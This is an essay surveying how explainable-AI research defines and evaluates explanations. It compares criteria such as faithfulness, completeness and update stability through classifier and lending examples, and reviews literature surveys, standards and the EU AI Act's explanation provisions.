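| Explanation stability | – | – | Consistent | Continuity | – | – | – |
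| Repeatability | – | – | Stable | Consistency | – | – | – |
| Robust predictions | Transferability | Reliability, robustness | – | – | Sensitivity | – | – |
| Fit with prior knowledge | – | – | Coherence | Coherence | – | – | – |
| Actionability | – | – | Actionability | Context | – | – | Be actionable |
| Control over the explanation | – | – | Interactiveness | Controllability | – | – | – |
| Reversibility | – | – | Interactiveness | – | – | Support efficient correction | Be reversible |
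| Adherence | – | – | Interactiveness | – | – | Learn from user behavior | Always honour feedback |
| Update stability | – | – | – | – | – | Update and adapt cautiously | – |
| Visible effects of feedback | – | – | – | – | Interaction gulfs | Convey the consequences of user actions | Show incremental changes |
| Trust | Trust | Trust | Trust vs. performance | – | – | – | – |
| Fairness | Fair and ethical decision-making | Fairness | – | – | – | Mitigate social biases | – |

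### One property with several names

Faithfulness is called "soundness" on two of the lists and "correctness" on another, and translating between them is difficult because researchers also measure it differently. Suppose a small decision tree imitates the hockey classifier and chooses the same folder for 95 of 100 messages. Sokol and Flach suggest measuring soundness by comparing the two models' outputs, so they could report the 95% as soundness. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) measures faithfulness similarly, by how well someone could recreate the model's output from the explanation. Nauta and colleagues would call the same 95% output-completeness.

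Papers also define "fidelity" differently. Sokol and Flach use it to cover both soundness and completeness, not only agreement between outputs. A developer comparing two methods by their published fidelity scores would first have to find out what each score measured.

### One name for several properties

Kulesza and colleagues call an explanation complete when it describes all of the underlying system. Sokol and Flach instead use completeness to mean how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that produced it, and they suggest measuring it as the share of cases to which the explanation applies.

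An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose 60 of 1,200 messages contain "Stanley". The explanation "messages with 'Stanley' are about hockey" applies to 5% of the messages, but it leaves out every other word the classifier uses. An account of one prediction that gives the weights of all forty words and the folder sizes omits nothing about that prediction, but it may apply to only one message.

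The difference in definitions affects practical advice. Sokol and Flach report a finding by Kulesza and colleagues that designers who can't have both completeness and soundness should choose completeness, and add that other researchers think this depends on the application. A designer who followed the advice using Sokol and Flach's definition would look for explanations that generalise, which isn't the property Kulesza and colleagues defined. Sokol and Flach also don't always keep to their own definition. They write that ordinary counterfactual explanations, such as "a shorter loan would have been approved", favour completeness because they are specific to one case, but by their definition that should count against completeness.

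Several other terms cause similar trouble:

- Sokol and Flach call a method "stable" if it gives the same explanation when run twice on the same input, which Nauta and colleagues call "consistency". Sokol and Flach use "consistent" for methods that explain similar inputs similarly, which is "continuity" in Co-12. They also expect a consistent method to give comparable explanations of the same input for different models.
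- An actionable explanation, for Sokol and Flach, shows a person how to get a better outcome, for example by repaying a loan before applying again. For Kulesza and colleagues, it is one the user can edit in order to correct the model. A rejected applicant might get the first kind of explanation and have no access to the second.
- Lipton's three kinds of transparency are properties of a model or its training. Sokol and Flach turn them into user tests of how well people understand a model, so the result depends on who takes the test.
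- The "gulf of evaluation" is the time a user needs to understand an output and decide on a new change, according to Sankaran. Kulesza and colleagues use the term for the gap between the user's idea of the system and its actual state. Someone who quickly reaches a wrong conclusion has crossed only the first gulf.

### Criteria found mainly in the interactive lists

The lower half of the table has few entries from researchers who study only explanations. Lipton deliberately left out interactive learning. Nauta and colleagues include controllability, but they found only two papers that measured it, and both tested whether feedback improved the explanation. A system could score well on such a test without changing its predictions.

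Sokol and Flach combine several of these criteria into one, "interactiveness", which requires an explanation process that users can reverse and that takes their feedback into account. Their example is a user who takes back a wrong answer given during the conversation. Kulesza and colleagues want users to be able to reverse changes to the model itself, which matters more when a bad correction could misfile hundreds of messages.

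In their later work on interactive explanations, Sokol and Flach distinguish EluciDebug and their own Glass-Box from interactive charts of a model's behaviour, which let users change only what the interface displays. All three are "interactive", but only EluciDebug could let a user correct the misfiled Blue Jays message.

Update stability is the rarest of the interactive criteria. Only Amershi and colleagues list it separately, as a guideline to limit disruptive changes when a system adapts. Kulesza and colleagues want users to see the effects of each correction, but none of their principles requires unrelated predictions to stay the same.

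### Model, explanation, interface and person

Many of these confusions arise because the lists mix properties of different things. For the hockey classifier, it helps to separate four levels:

- The model: how many words it uses, how accurate it is, and how its predictions change after a correction.
- The explanation: whether the highlighted words have the weights shown, and how many words it leaves out.
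- The interface: whether there is an undo button, how quickly the screen responds, and whether it marks changed predictions.
- The person: whether she understands the classifier, trusts it and knows when to overrule it.

Sankaran's list applies parsimony to the model, which should have few relevant components, while Sokol and Flach's list applies it to the explanation, which should be short enough not to overwhelm anyone. A classifier that uses 10,000 words but has a three-word explanation is parsimonious only in Sokol and Flach's sense. If a developer described it simply as "parsimonious", a reader might wrongly conclude that it was easy to inspect.

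The criteria for robustness overlap less than their names suggest. Sankaran's sensitivity and Doshi-Velez and Kim's robustness concern how a model performs when its inputs or parameters vary, while Nauta and colleagues' continuity concerns the model's explanations. If deleting one word from a message doesn't change the prediction of hockey but replaces all three words highlighted to explain it, the prediction is robust but the explanation is unstable. Improving the model's robustness wouldn't necessarily fix the explanation.

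Moving up a level can also hide a missing step in an argument. A faithful explanation may help people understand a model, and understanding may help them rely on it appropriately, but earlier experiments found that neither step is guaranteed. Microsoft's *Guideline 11*, on explaining why a system did something, warns that merely having an explanation can raise trust and cause over-reliance. An interface can therefore follow the guideline and still leave users worse at spotting mistakes.

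*Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) sorts the criteria in a similar way. It assigns plausibility and satisfaction to human understanding, faithfulness to the trustworthiness of the explanation algorithm, fairness and privacy to the model, and accountability to the system as a whole. Transparency appears in two of its groups, so anyone sorting criteria by level must still decide which meaning of a word the original researchers intended.

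### Ten words or all of them

Even with clear definitions, a designer can't always satisfy every criterion. Kulesza and colleagues started the hockey classifier with only ten words, so its word list could be faithful, complete and short at once.

Users soon lengthened the list to about 36 words on average, which suggests that people can cope with more than ten words if they choose most of them. But when there were many labels, using every word made the classifier more accurate.

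A designer who wants that accuracy could let the classifier use every word but show only the ten strongest. Suppose a message contains forty words the classifier knows, and the two folders are the same size. Each of the ten strongest words multiplies the odds of hockey by 1.23. Each of the other thirty favours baseball, but only by a factor of 1.08. The odds of hockey are

$$\frac{1.23^{10}}{1.08^{30}}\approx\frac{7.9}{10.1}\approx 0.79$$

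The classifier predicts baseball, with a probability of about 56%, but every word in the explanation is evidence for hockey. The diagnosis depends on which list of criteria is used. By Nauta and colleagues' definitions, the explanation is correct but incomplete, because the ten weights it shows are true but thirty are missing. The explanation would fail Sokol and Flach's test of soundness if they compared the prediction it suggests with the classifier's actual prediction.

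Showing all forty words would account for the whole prediction but take longer to read. A designer could instead show the ten strongest words and one line for the combined effect of the rest, "other words: 10 to 1 for baseball". This explanation is short and still accounts for the whole prediction. But a user who thinks the prediction is wrong can't tell which of the thirty hidden words to correct, so the shorter explanation is less actionable.

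### Instant updates or better ones

The designer also has to choose how quickly the classifier responds to corrections. Kulesza and colleagues chose naive Bayes partly because it could use feedback in real time. Suppose a more accurate model needs 20 seconds to retrain, and the user takes 10 seconds to decide on each correction. In half an hour she could make 180 corrections with instant updates but only 60 if she waited for each retraining. Each correction to the slower model would have to help three times as much to produce the same total improvement.

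Sankaran's "gulf of execution" is the time a program takes to respond, so by that measure the faster model is better. Under Microsoft's guidelines, a system should either update immediately or tell users how their actions will affect its future behaviour. The slower model would satisfy this with a message such as "similar emails will move to baseball tonight". But if the overnight update also moved forty unrelated messages, it could break the guideline on limiting disruptive changes.

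The designer could combine the two approaches by updating a simple model immediately and retraining a better one overnight. However, the explanations the user saw during the day would not be faithful to the new model that replaces the simple one. The new model might also reverse some of the user's corrections, and the user would reasonably think the system had ignored them.

The best choice depends on how the classifier will be used. Kulesza and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants her colleague Bob's emails about hockey to go into a sports folder, separate from his emails about work. The hockey season may be over before she has enough examples to train an ordinary classifier, so a short word list and instant updates suit her well. A company that sorts millions of messages and already has thousands of labels would probably do better with a model that uses all the words and retrains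 more slowly, since few of its users will inspect the model.

### Whose priorities

Alice builds, corrects and uses her own classifier. In larger systems, different people do these things and want different properties. Tomsett and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles. In a bank's lending system, they would be:

- creators, who build the system
- operators, who enter applications and read the results
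- executors, who make the lending decisions
- decision-subjects, who apply for the loans
- data-subjects, whose records helped train the model
- examiners, who audit the system

A rejected loan applicant would like to know exactly how much less she needs to borrow to be approved. The bank may not want to tell her, because enough precise answers could let someone copy or manipulate the model. Sokol and Flach note that counterfactual explanations of rule-based models are likely to reveal the exact thresholds, and suggest vaguer wording such as "slightly more", which protects the bank but tells the applicant less. Explanations that cite similar past cases may help the applicant, but they can reveal the training records of other people. An auditor usually needs more detail than the bank or the people in those records would want customers to have.

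Actionable explanations can also make a model less accurate. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits. If someone owes $4,000 on a limit of $10,000, her ratio is 40%. Raising the limit to $16,000 cuts the ratio to 25%, but she still owes $4,000 and is no better able to repay it. The explanation has worked for her, but it has made the ratio a worse guide to risk for the lender.

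People in the same role can have different needs too. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect a doctor at the bedside to need an explanation she can understand quickly, while a scientist may be willing to study one for hours. They also suggest that experts may prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one. A designer who assumes shorter is always better could therefore disappoint the most knowledgeable users.

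*How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (2020) sorts earlier research by its assumptions about users' mindsets, their involvement and the knowledge they should gain. All three can change within a day. A doctor who wants a quick reason at the bedside may want the full model that afternoon, when she investigates why it was wrong. Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, accordingly argue that researchers should weigh the criteria differently for different uses, such as debugging a model and supporting a decision.

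### Attempts to merge the lists

*Unifying VXAI* (2025) tries to combine earlier criteria for evaluating explanations into one framework. For parsimony, earlier authors variously asked for explanations that were simple, short, limited to relevant parts or concentrated in their information, and some included other properties under the same heading. The framework limits parsimony to conciseness and makes truthfulness a separate criterion. It leaves out general understandability because measuring it requires testing people.

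This makes the framework tidier and lets researchers run its tests automatically. It also removes much of what Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted interpretability to achieve. *Unifying VXAI* accepts that only tests with people can establish whether an explanation is interpretable, and treats parsimony as a proxy. Two explanations of a loan decision could get the same parsimony score even if applicants understood only one of them.

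A single overall score would hide the conflicts between criteria. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* notes that simplifying an explanation removes detail and may make it less faithful, and that the trade-offs depend on the model and on how researchers formalise each property. The three conditions that Barbiero and colleagues proposed in 2026 avoid some of these conflicts because they apply to a single kind of user. A bank would need separate conditions for its applicants, loan officers and auditors, and would still have to decide whose needs came first.

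## Why there are no standard definitions or tests

Researchers have complained about the lack of agreed definitions for at least ten years. Lipton wrote in 2016 that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, although conference papers used it as if it were a mathematical term. A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim found little consensus on what interpretability was or how to measure it. In *GFGE*, an attempt to describe every kind of explanation in one framework, Zhong (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about how interpretability relates to explainability.

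### What papers contain and what practitioners do

To measure the problem, Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explainability, mainly from 2023 and 2024, at three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do.

| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
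| Shows a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model | 76% |
| Tests faithfulness | 56% |
| Studies interactive explanations | 18% |
| Proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Gives a formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| Runs a user study | 11% |

At least 65% of the papers must have claimed a concrete benefit without running a user study. Researchers can show some benefits, such as a more accurate model, without one, but they need a user study to show that explanations help people find a model's mistakes.

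The language model recorded what papers claimed, not whether the claims were true. The researchers checked 25 of its answers, chosen at random, by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The small percentages in the table are the least certain, because if the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers that had no formal definition, it would report about 12% even if no paper had one. Only mathematical definitions counted, so a paper that explained its aim carefully in words would have been recorded as having none. The 77% figure is more reliable, and the researchers found similar patterns at two other conferences, one on computer vision and one on language.

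Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers, published at twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020, that each introduced an explanation method. One in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. Of the 312, 58% had some quantitative evaluation and 22% had a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about 5% of all the papers.

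Nauta and colleagues saw some improvement over time. The share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell, while user studies stayed at around 20%. The later figure of 11% doesn't show a decline in user studies, because the two reviews covered different conferences and selected papers differently.

A quantitative test can also measure the wrong thing. Of the papers with quantitative evaluation, 73 tested exactly one of the twelve Co-12 properties, often coherence, which is whether an explanation matches what people already believe. A plausible explanation can score well on such a test even if it is not faithful to the model.

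Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations. They named 40 methods, including the 16 for feature attribution. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented and 16 because it was popular, but only 10 because it was backed by rigorous research. Fifteen (44%) said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those assumed they were because the explanations matched their expectations.

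Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The researchers acknowledge that people who find explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and they cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Twenty-four of the respondents worked at universities and only six in industry. Even if the sample had been random, it is so small that the 44% figure could correspond to about 30% to 60% of the wider group. The survey is good evidence that experienced people have trouble checking explanations, but it doesn't reliably show how many do.

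### Different purposes and audiences

One proposed cause is that people want explanations for different reasons. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, compare a service robot with a system under investigation after an accident. Someone who asks the robot why it took a long route mostly wants to feel comfortable with it and use it better. Sheh and Monteath think a plausible explanation may serve her better than a true one that is harder to understand. An accident investigator needs the real reason, and may also need to know how the training data led to the fault, which can show where the system will fail next.

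A test that scores explanations on faithfulness would suit the investigator but could give a low score to an explanation that satisfies the robot's user. Moshkovitz and colleagues also accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a person only wants to know whether to rely on one output. Their respondents had different aims, with 20 wanting to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, 18 to debug a model and three to comply with regulations.

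These differences are a good reason not to expect one test for every use, but they don't explain why there are so few agreed tests for any single use, such as debugging. Researchers can define a narrow aim precisely, as they have with counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would reverse the prediction, so anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the changed input. Some changes are impossible, such as an applicant becoming five years younger, so researchers added the requirement that the person be able to make the change. They could test that version too.

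### Different vocabularies

Researchers in several fields study explanations. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) observe that AI researchers tend to write about "explainable AI" and consider the whole system, while machine-learning researchers write about "interpretability" and focus on how the algorithm decides. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) draw a distinction for physics between a model's structure and its scientific content.

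| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | Describes the system's logic, or a representation of it | The user's ability to understand that logic |
| Rudin and colleagues | Designing a model that people can read | Explaining an opaque model afterwards |
| Nauta and colleagues | Same as explainability | Same as interpretability |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Being able to understand how a model reaches its output | Being able to connect that understanding to existing scientific knowledge |
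| Zhong | How far an observer can make sense of something | Being able to construct and communicate an account of it |

The choice of definition affects how the pneumonia model is judged. Rudin and colleagues would call it interpretable, with no need for a separate explanation, because its developers could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. For Gambhir and colleagues, the asthma link became explainable only when someone connected it with the aggressive treatment those patients received. Rosenfeld and Richardson would ask whether the model's users had understood its logic.

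Rudin and colleagues complain that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, and say that even they find the literature very difficult to follow. New terms don't always help. Sheh and Monteath propose three dimensions for classifying explanations, but they swap the names of two of the dimensions when they apply them to accident investigations.

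Inconsistent terminology wastes readers' time and makes results easy to misapply, but shared terminology wouldn't provide tests. Zhong describes the definitions in *GFGE* as working definitions, not measurement scales. Differences between fields also can't explain why formal definitions are rare within machine learning. All 617 papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' review came from machine-learning conferences.

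### What researchers gain from publishing methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, building methods before deciding what those methods should achieve. They want conference reviewers to treat a well-defined problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right. The figure of 77% fits their view that the field favours new methods. So does Nauta and colleagues' finding that 312 (86%) of the 361 relevant papers they found introduced a method, while the other 49 only applied or evaluated existing ones.

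But finding out what reviewers reward would require comparing accepted papers with rejected ones, which neither review did. Researchers may prefer building methods, or find user studies too slow and expensive, which Moshkovitz and colleagues mention as anecdotal reasons for the shortage of such studies. They also note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which suggests that a field's habits affect how often researchers run them.

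About 74% of the 617 papers claimed to compare their approach with existing methods, so the shortage of standard tests doesn't come from researchers ignoring each other's work. But without an agreed test, researchers can choose their own measure for the comparison. Practitioners who choose a method for its popularity or documentation put little pressure on researchers to settle which one works best.

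### No answer key

A developer can score a classifier by comparing its predictions with human-supplied labels. An explanation of an opaque model usually has no known correct explanation to compare it with, and different tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results for the same explanation method.

Many methods also have settings that nobody has tied to a clear question. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of LIME, whose users must choose how large a neighbourhood of altered inputs to consider.

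Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 0.58 to an applicant who earns $38,000. The score rises by 0.01 for each extra $1,000 up to $40,000, then falls by 0.02 for each $1,000 after that. A simple explanation of the effect of income could draw a straight line between two points, one on each side of the applicant:

| Neighbourhood | Score at the lower end | Score at the upper end | Apparent effect of more income |
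|---|---|---|---|
| $36,000 to $40,000 | 0.56 | 0.60 | Raises the score |
| $26,000 to $50,000 | 0.46 | 0.40 | Lowers the score |

LIME fits its line to many points, but changing the size of the neighbourhood can reverse its result in the same way. The narrow and wide lines each describe the model correctly over their own range. The narrow one is more useful to an applicant who expects a small raise, and the wide one to an applicant about to start a job that pays $50,000. An answer key would first have to specify which applicant's question the explanation was meant to answer.

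This cause seems more basic than vocabulary or publishing habits, because researchers could fix both and still have nothing to score most explanations against. Moshkovitz and colleagues also heard from nine people who used only glass-box models, where faithfulness isn't in doubt, and three of them still said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Nine people are too few to generalise from, but their answers suggest that people also lack a way to judge whether a correct explanation is good.

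Researchers who study explanations rarely measure responsiveness. The lack of an answer key also doesn't justify this, because they can compare a system's response with the user's request, as in Kumar and colleagues' control metric.

### Metrics without a link to real tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluation into three kinds. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do real work with the system, such as diagnosing patients. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified version of the task. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a proxy that needs no people, such as the number of words in an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly for kinds of model that user studies have already shown to be interpretable.

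Researchers have good reasons to prefer proxies to user studies. Nauta and colleagues note that user studies are hard to repeat and favour simple explanations that match people's expectations, and that small changes in a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could test. An early user study might also lead researchers to abandon a promising idea before they have had time to develop it.

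However, an explanation may score well on a proxy without being useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion in a breast scan. If the radiologist has already seen the lesion, she learns nothing from the map about the diagnosis or what to do next. The paper also cites tests in which simpler methods steered language models better than features found by sparse autoencoders did.

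They propose checking each metric against a particular task. Suppose a researcher has ten ways of explaining the hockey classifier. She scores each one with a deletion test, then gives each to a different group of people who have half an hour to correct the classifier. If the explanations with the best scores also lead to the best classifiers, developers could use the deletion test in place of that user study. They would need a separate experiment to learn whether it also predicts how well people spot wrong predictions. These checks matter because easy measures can miss what is important, as trust ratings did in Bhattacharya and colleagues' study of health workers.

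Only 12 of the 34 practitioners had used a quantitative metric to check their explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues say this is because nobody has shown that the metrics are relevant to practitioners' work. That's plausible, but the survey included no question about why people hadn't used metrics. Some may not have known the metrics existed, or may have found them hard to apply.

### Common terms from standards bodies

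A standards body can choose one meaning for a word, but agreeing on a test doesn't make the test good. The two main attempts to establish common terms reflect this difference.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021:

- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
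- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy means the same thing as faithfulness. The principle of knowledge limits is less common in the academic lists. It would favour an apartment-price model that gave no price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because its training data included nothing similar. NIST's principles are voluntary and don't set a passing score for any of the four properties. None of the four concerns whether a system changes when a user corrects it.

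In September 2025, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC jointly published the technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025). They acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopt "explainability" as the umbrella term. They define it as a property of an AI system that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour.

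This definition usefully makes explainability depend on an audience, so a system can be explainable to its developers but not to its customers. But it doesn't specify how much the audience has to understand, so two evaluators could look at the same users' scores on a test of their understanding of a system and disagree about whether it is explainable to them.

Besides definitions, TS 6254 sets out what different groups want from explanations, discusses explainability at each stage of a system's life and classifies the available methods. Its purpose is to describe these methods and give guidance on when to use them, and it includes a section on evaluating a system's explanations. But no section heading mentions user feedback or correction. The closest is "interactive exploration tools", listed as a form an explanation can take. Such a tool may let someone explore a model but not change it.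 ISO (2025) charges 204 Swiss francs for the specification, so it may also reach fewer researchers than the papers it draws together, many of which are free.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, creates legal duties, and two of its articles deal directly with explanations.

Article 13 covers high-risk systems, including those that assess whether people qualify for credit. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions on matters such as the system's accuracy and limitations.

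Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They have this right if the system's output contributed to a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that the organisation using the system must answer, not the system's provider. The right also applies when a person made the final decision with the system's help. It doesn't cover systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply.

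Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation but doesn't specify what form it should take. It doesn't specify whether a bank could use SHAP's list of top reasons, which can change from run to run, or whether the bank would have to check that the list is stable. It also doesn't specify whether the bank should instead give a counterfactual, such as "a shorter loan would have been approved".

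The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, postponed many of them. The text on EUR-Lex gives these new dates for the sections that include Article 13:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety law.

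Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply to it. Its practical effect before December 2027 is less clear, because it covers only high-risk systems and the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk. Until Article 13 applies, a bank may also lack the information it needs from the provider to write a good explanation.

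The delay is partly due to unfinished technical standards. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development. A provider therefore has no official test of whether a system is transparent enough for Article 13.

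Neither article requires a model to respond to feedback. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output. A loan officer could therefore approve an applicant the model had wrongly rejected, but the model might reject the next similar applicant for the same reason.

The Act's transitional rules could discourage large corrections. A high-risk system on the market before the new date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A provider that redesigned an unfair lending model could therefore take on duties it would have avoided by leaving the model alone.

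### Whether foundations or methods should come first

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should settle what explanations are for, and how to test them, before building many more methods. Otherwise, they say, results can't accumulate, because each paper pursues a slightly different goal. They don't want work on methods to stop. Their argument applies to methods that claim to help developers, experts or users, and they exempt research that studies a model's internal workings for scientific understanding.

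They offer a five-point checklist for papers:

- Definition: does the paper say precisely what it wants to explain, for whom and for what use?
- Falsifiable claims: could an experiment show that the main claim is wrong?
- Faithfulness: does the paper test whether the explanation matches the model, in a way that suits its aim?
- Application: does it describe a concrete use instead of a vague benefit such as "helps trust"?
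- Evaluation in context: have the intended users tried the explanation on the intended task?

Moshkovitz and colleagues say that each of these points has been met by some existing paper, though perhaps no single paper meets them all. Kulesza and colleagues' study of EluciDebug comes close. It had a definite aim, took its explanations directly from a readable model, and compared EluciDebug with labelling alone, a test EluciDebug could have failed. But the participants sorted public discussion posts instead of their own email, so the test only partly matched the intended setting.

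The checklist omits responsiveness. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise explanations that people can't act on and warn that a correction may break a model's behaviour elsewhere, but a paper could meet all five points without measuring adherence or update stability.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider three arguments for putting methods first. One is that many current methods are so flawed that theories built on them would be wasted, so researchers should discard the bad ones and try new ideas. They reply that foundations can be goals and tests that future methods would have to meet, and needn't be theorems about existing methods.

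A more practical argument is that new methods can help people now, while foundational work may take years. The 26 practitioners who found explanations helpful give this some support, although many of them couldn't check the explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues think that sound principles would bring larger and more lasting gains, but they can't yet point to gains in this field as large as they hope for.

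The last argument is that researchers may come to agree by trying things out. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, advanced this way, and its methods worked long before anyone could explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, the accuracy of its predictions on shared tests. Research on explanations has no such measure, so more methods would probably add to the confusion.

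This reply is persuasive, but it supports shared tests more than shared definitions. Adebayo and colleagues didn't need the field to agree on what an explanation is before they ran their weight-randomisation test, and the test was specific enough for later researchers to repeat and question. Researchers who disagree about what "interpretable" means could likewise compare methods by how well they help people correct a classifier.

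### Whether one definition could serve everyone

Some researchers doubt that a single definition is worth having. Krishnan argues in the philosophy paper *Against interpretability* (2019) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property captures it. In Krishnan's view, people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as decisions that are justified or free of discrimination. If there are other ways to get those things, treating interpretability as the problem rules out good solutions too early.

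An auditor who suspects that a lending model discriminates against women could test for this without defining interpretability. She could change only the applicant's recorded sex and see whether the score changes. She could also compare how often the model approves men and women with similar finances. She would still need to define discrimination carefully.

Separate tests for fairness, safety and so on work for faults that someone has thought to look for. The developers of the pneumonia model had no obvious reason to test for the asthma link, and found it only by reading the model. Their experience suggests that such tests can't fully replace inspection, though it doesn't show that every purpose needs the same definition.

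Gambhir and colleagues take a more moderate position. Unlike Krishnan, they think every scientific use needs at least some interpretability and explainability, but they regard how much of each as a choice that a scientist makes to suit the task. Physicists sometimes train a model to reproduce the results of a slow simulation faster. The model can be opaque inside, provided that it reproduces the simulation accurately and physicists know where it stops working. If scientists claim to have discovered a new physical law with a model, the model needs much closer inspection, because other scientists have to check the result and connect it with what they already know.

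One drawback of letting each developer choose a definition is that a company can pick one its product already meets. A bank could define a good explanation as a short list of reasons, produce one with SHAP and declare success, even if a second run would give a different list.

Zhong's framework could limit this without imposing one definition. It involves recording how someone produced an explanation, including the question, the audience, the sources of evidence and the assumptions. For the bank's list, the record could include the background sample that SHAP used, which would help an auditor see why another run gave different reasons. Zhong says a completed record doesn't show that an explanation is faithful or that anyone understood it.

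Although Moshkovitz and colleagues call for foundations, they partly agree with this view. They list a formal definition of explanation as the field's "holy grail", but they don't want a single universal benchmark. They think each evaluation should state the task, the people involved and what would count as success. Under that approach, the bank and its regulator would have to choose a test before the bank chose a method. If the explanation is supposed to help rejected applicants, the bank and regulator could test whether people who follow its advice are approved when they apply again.
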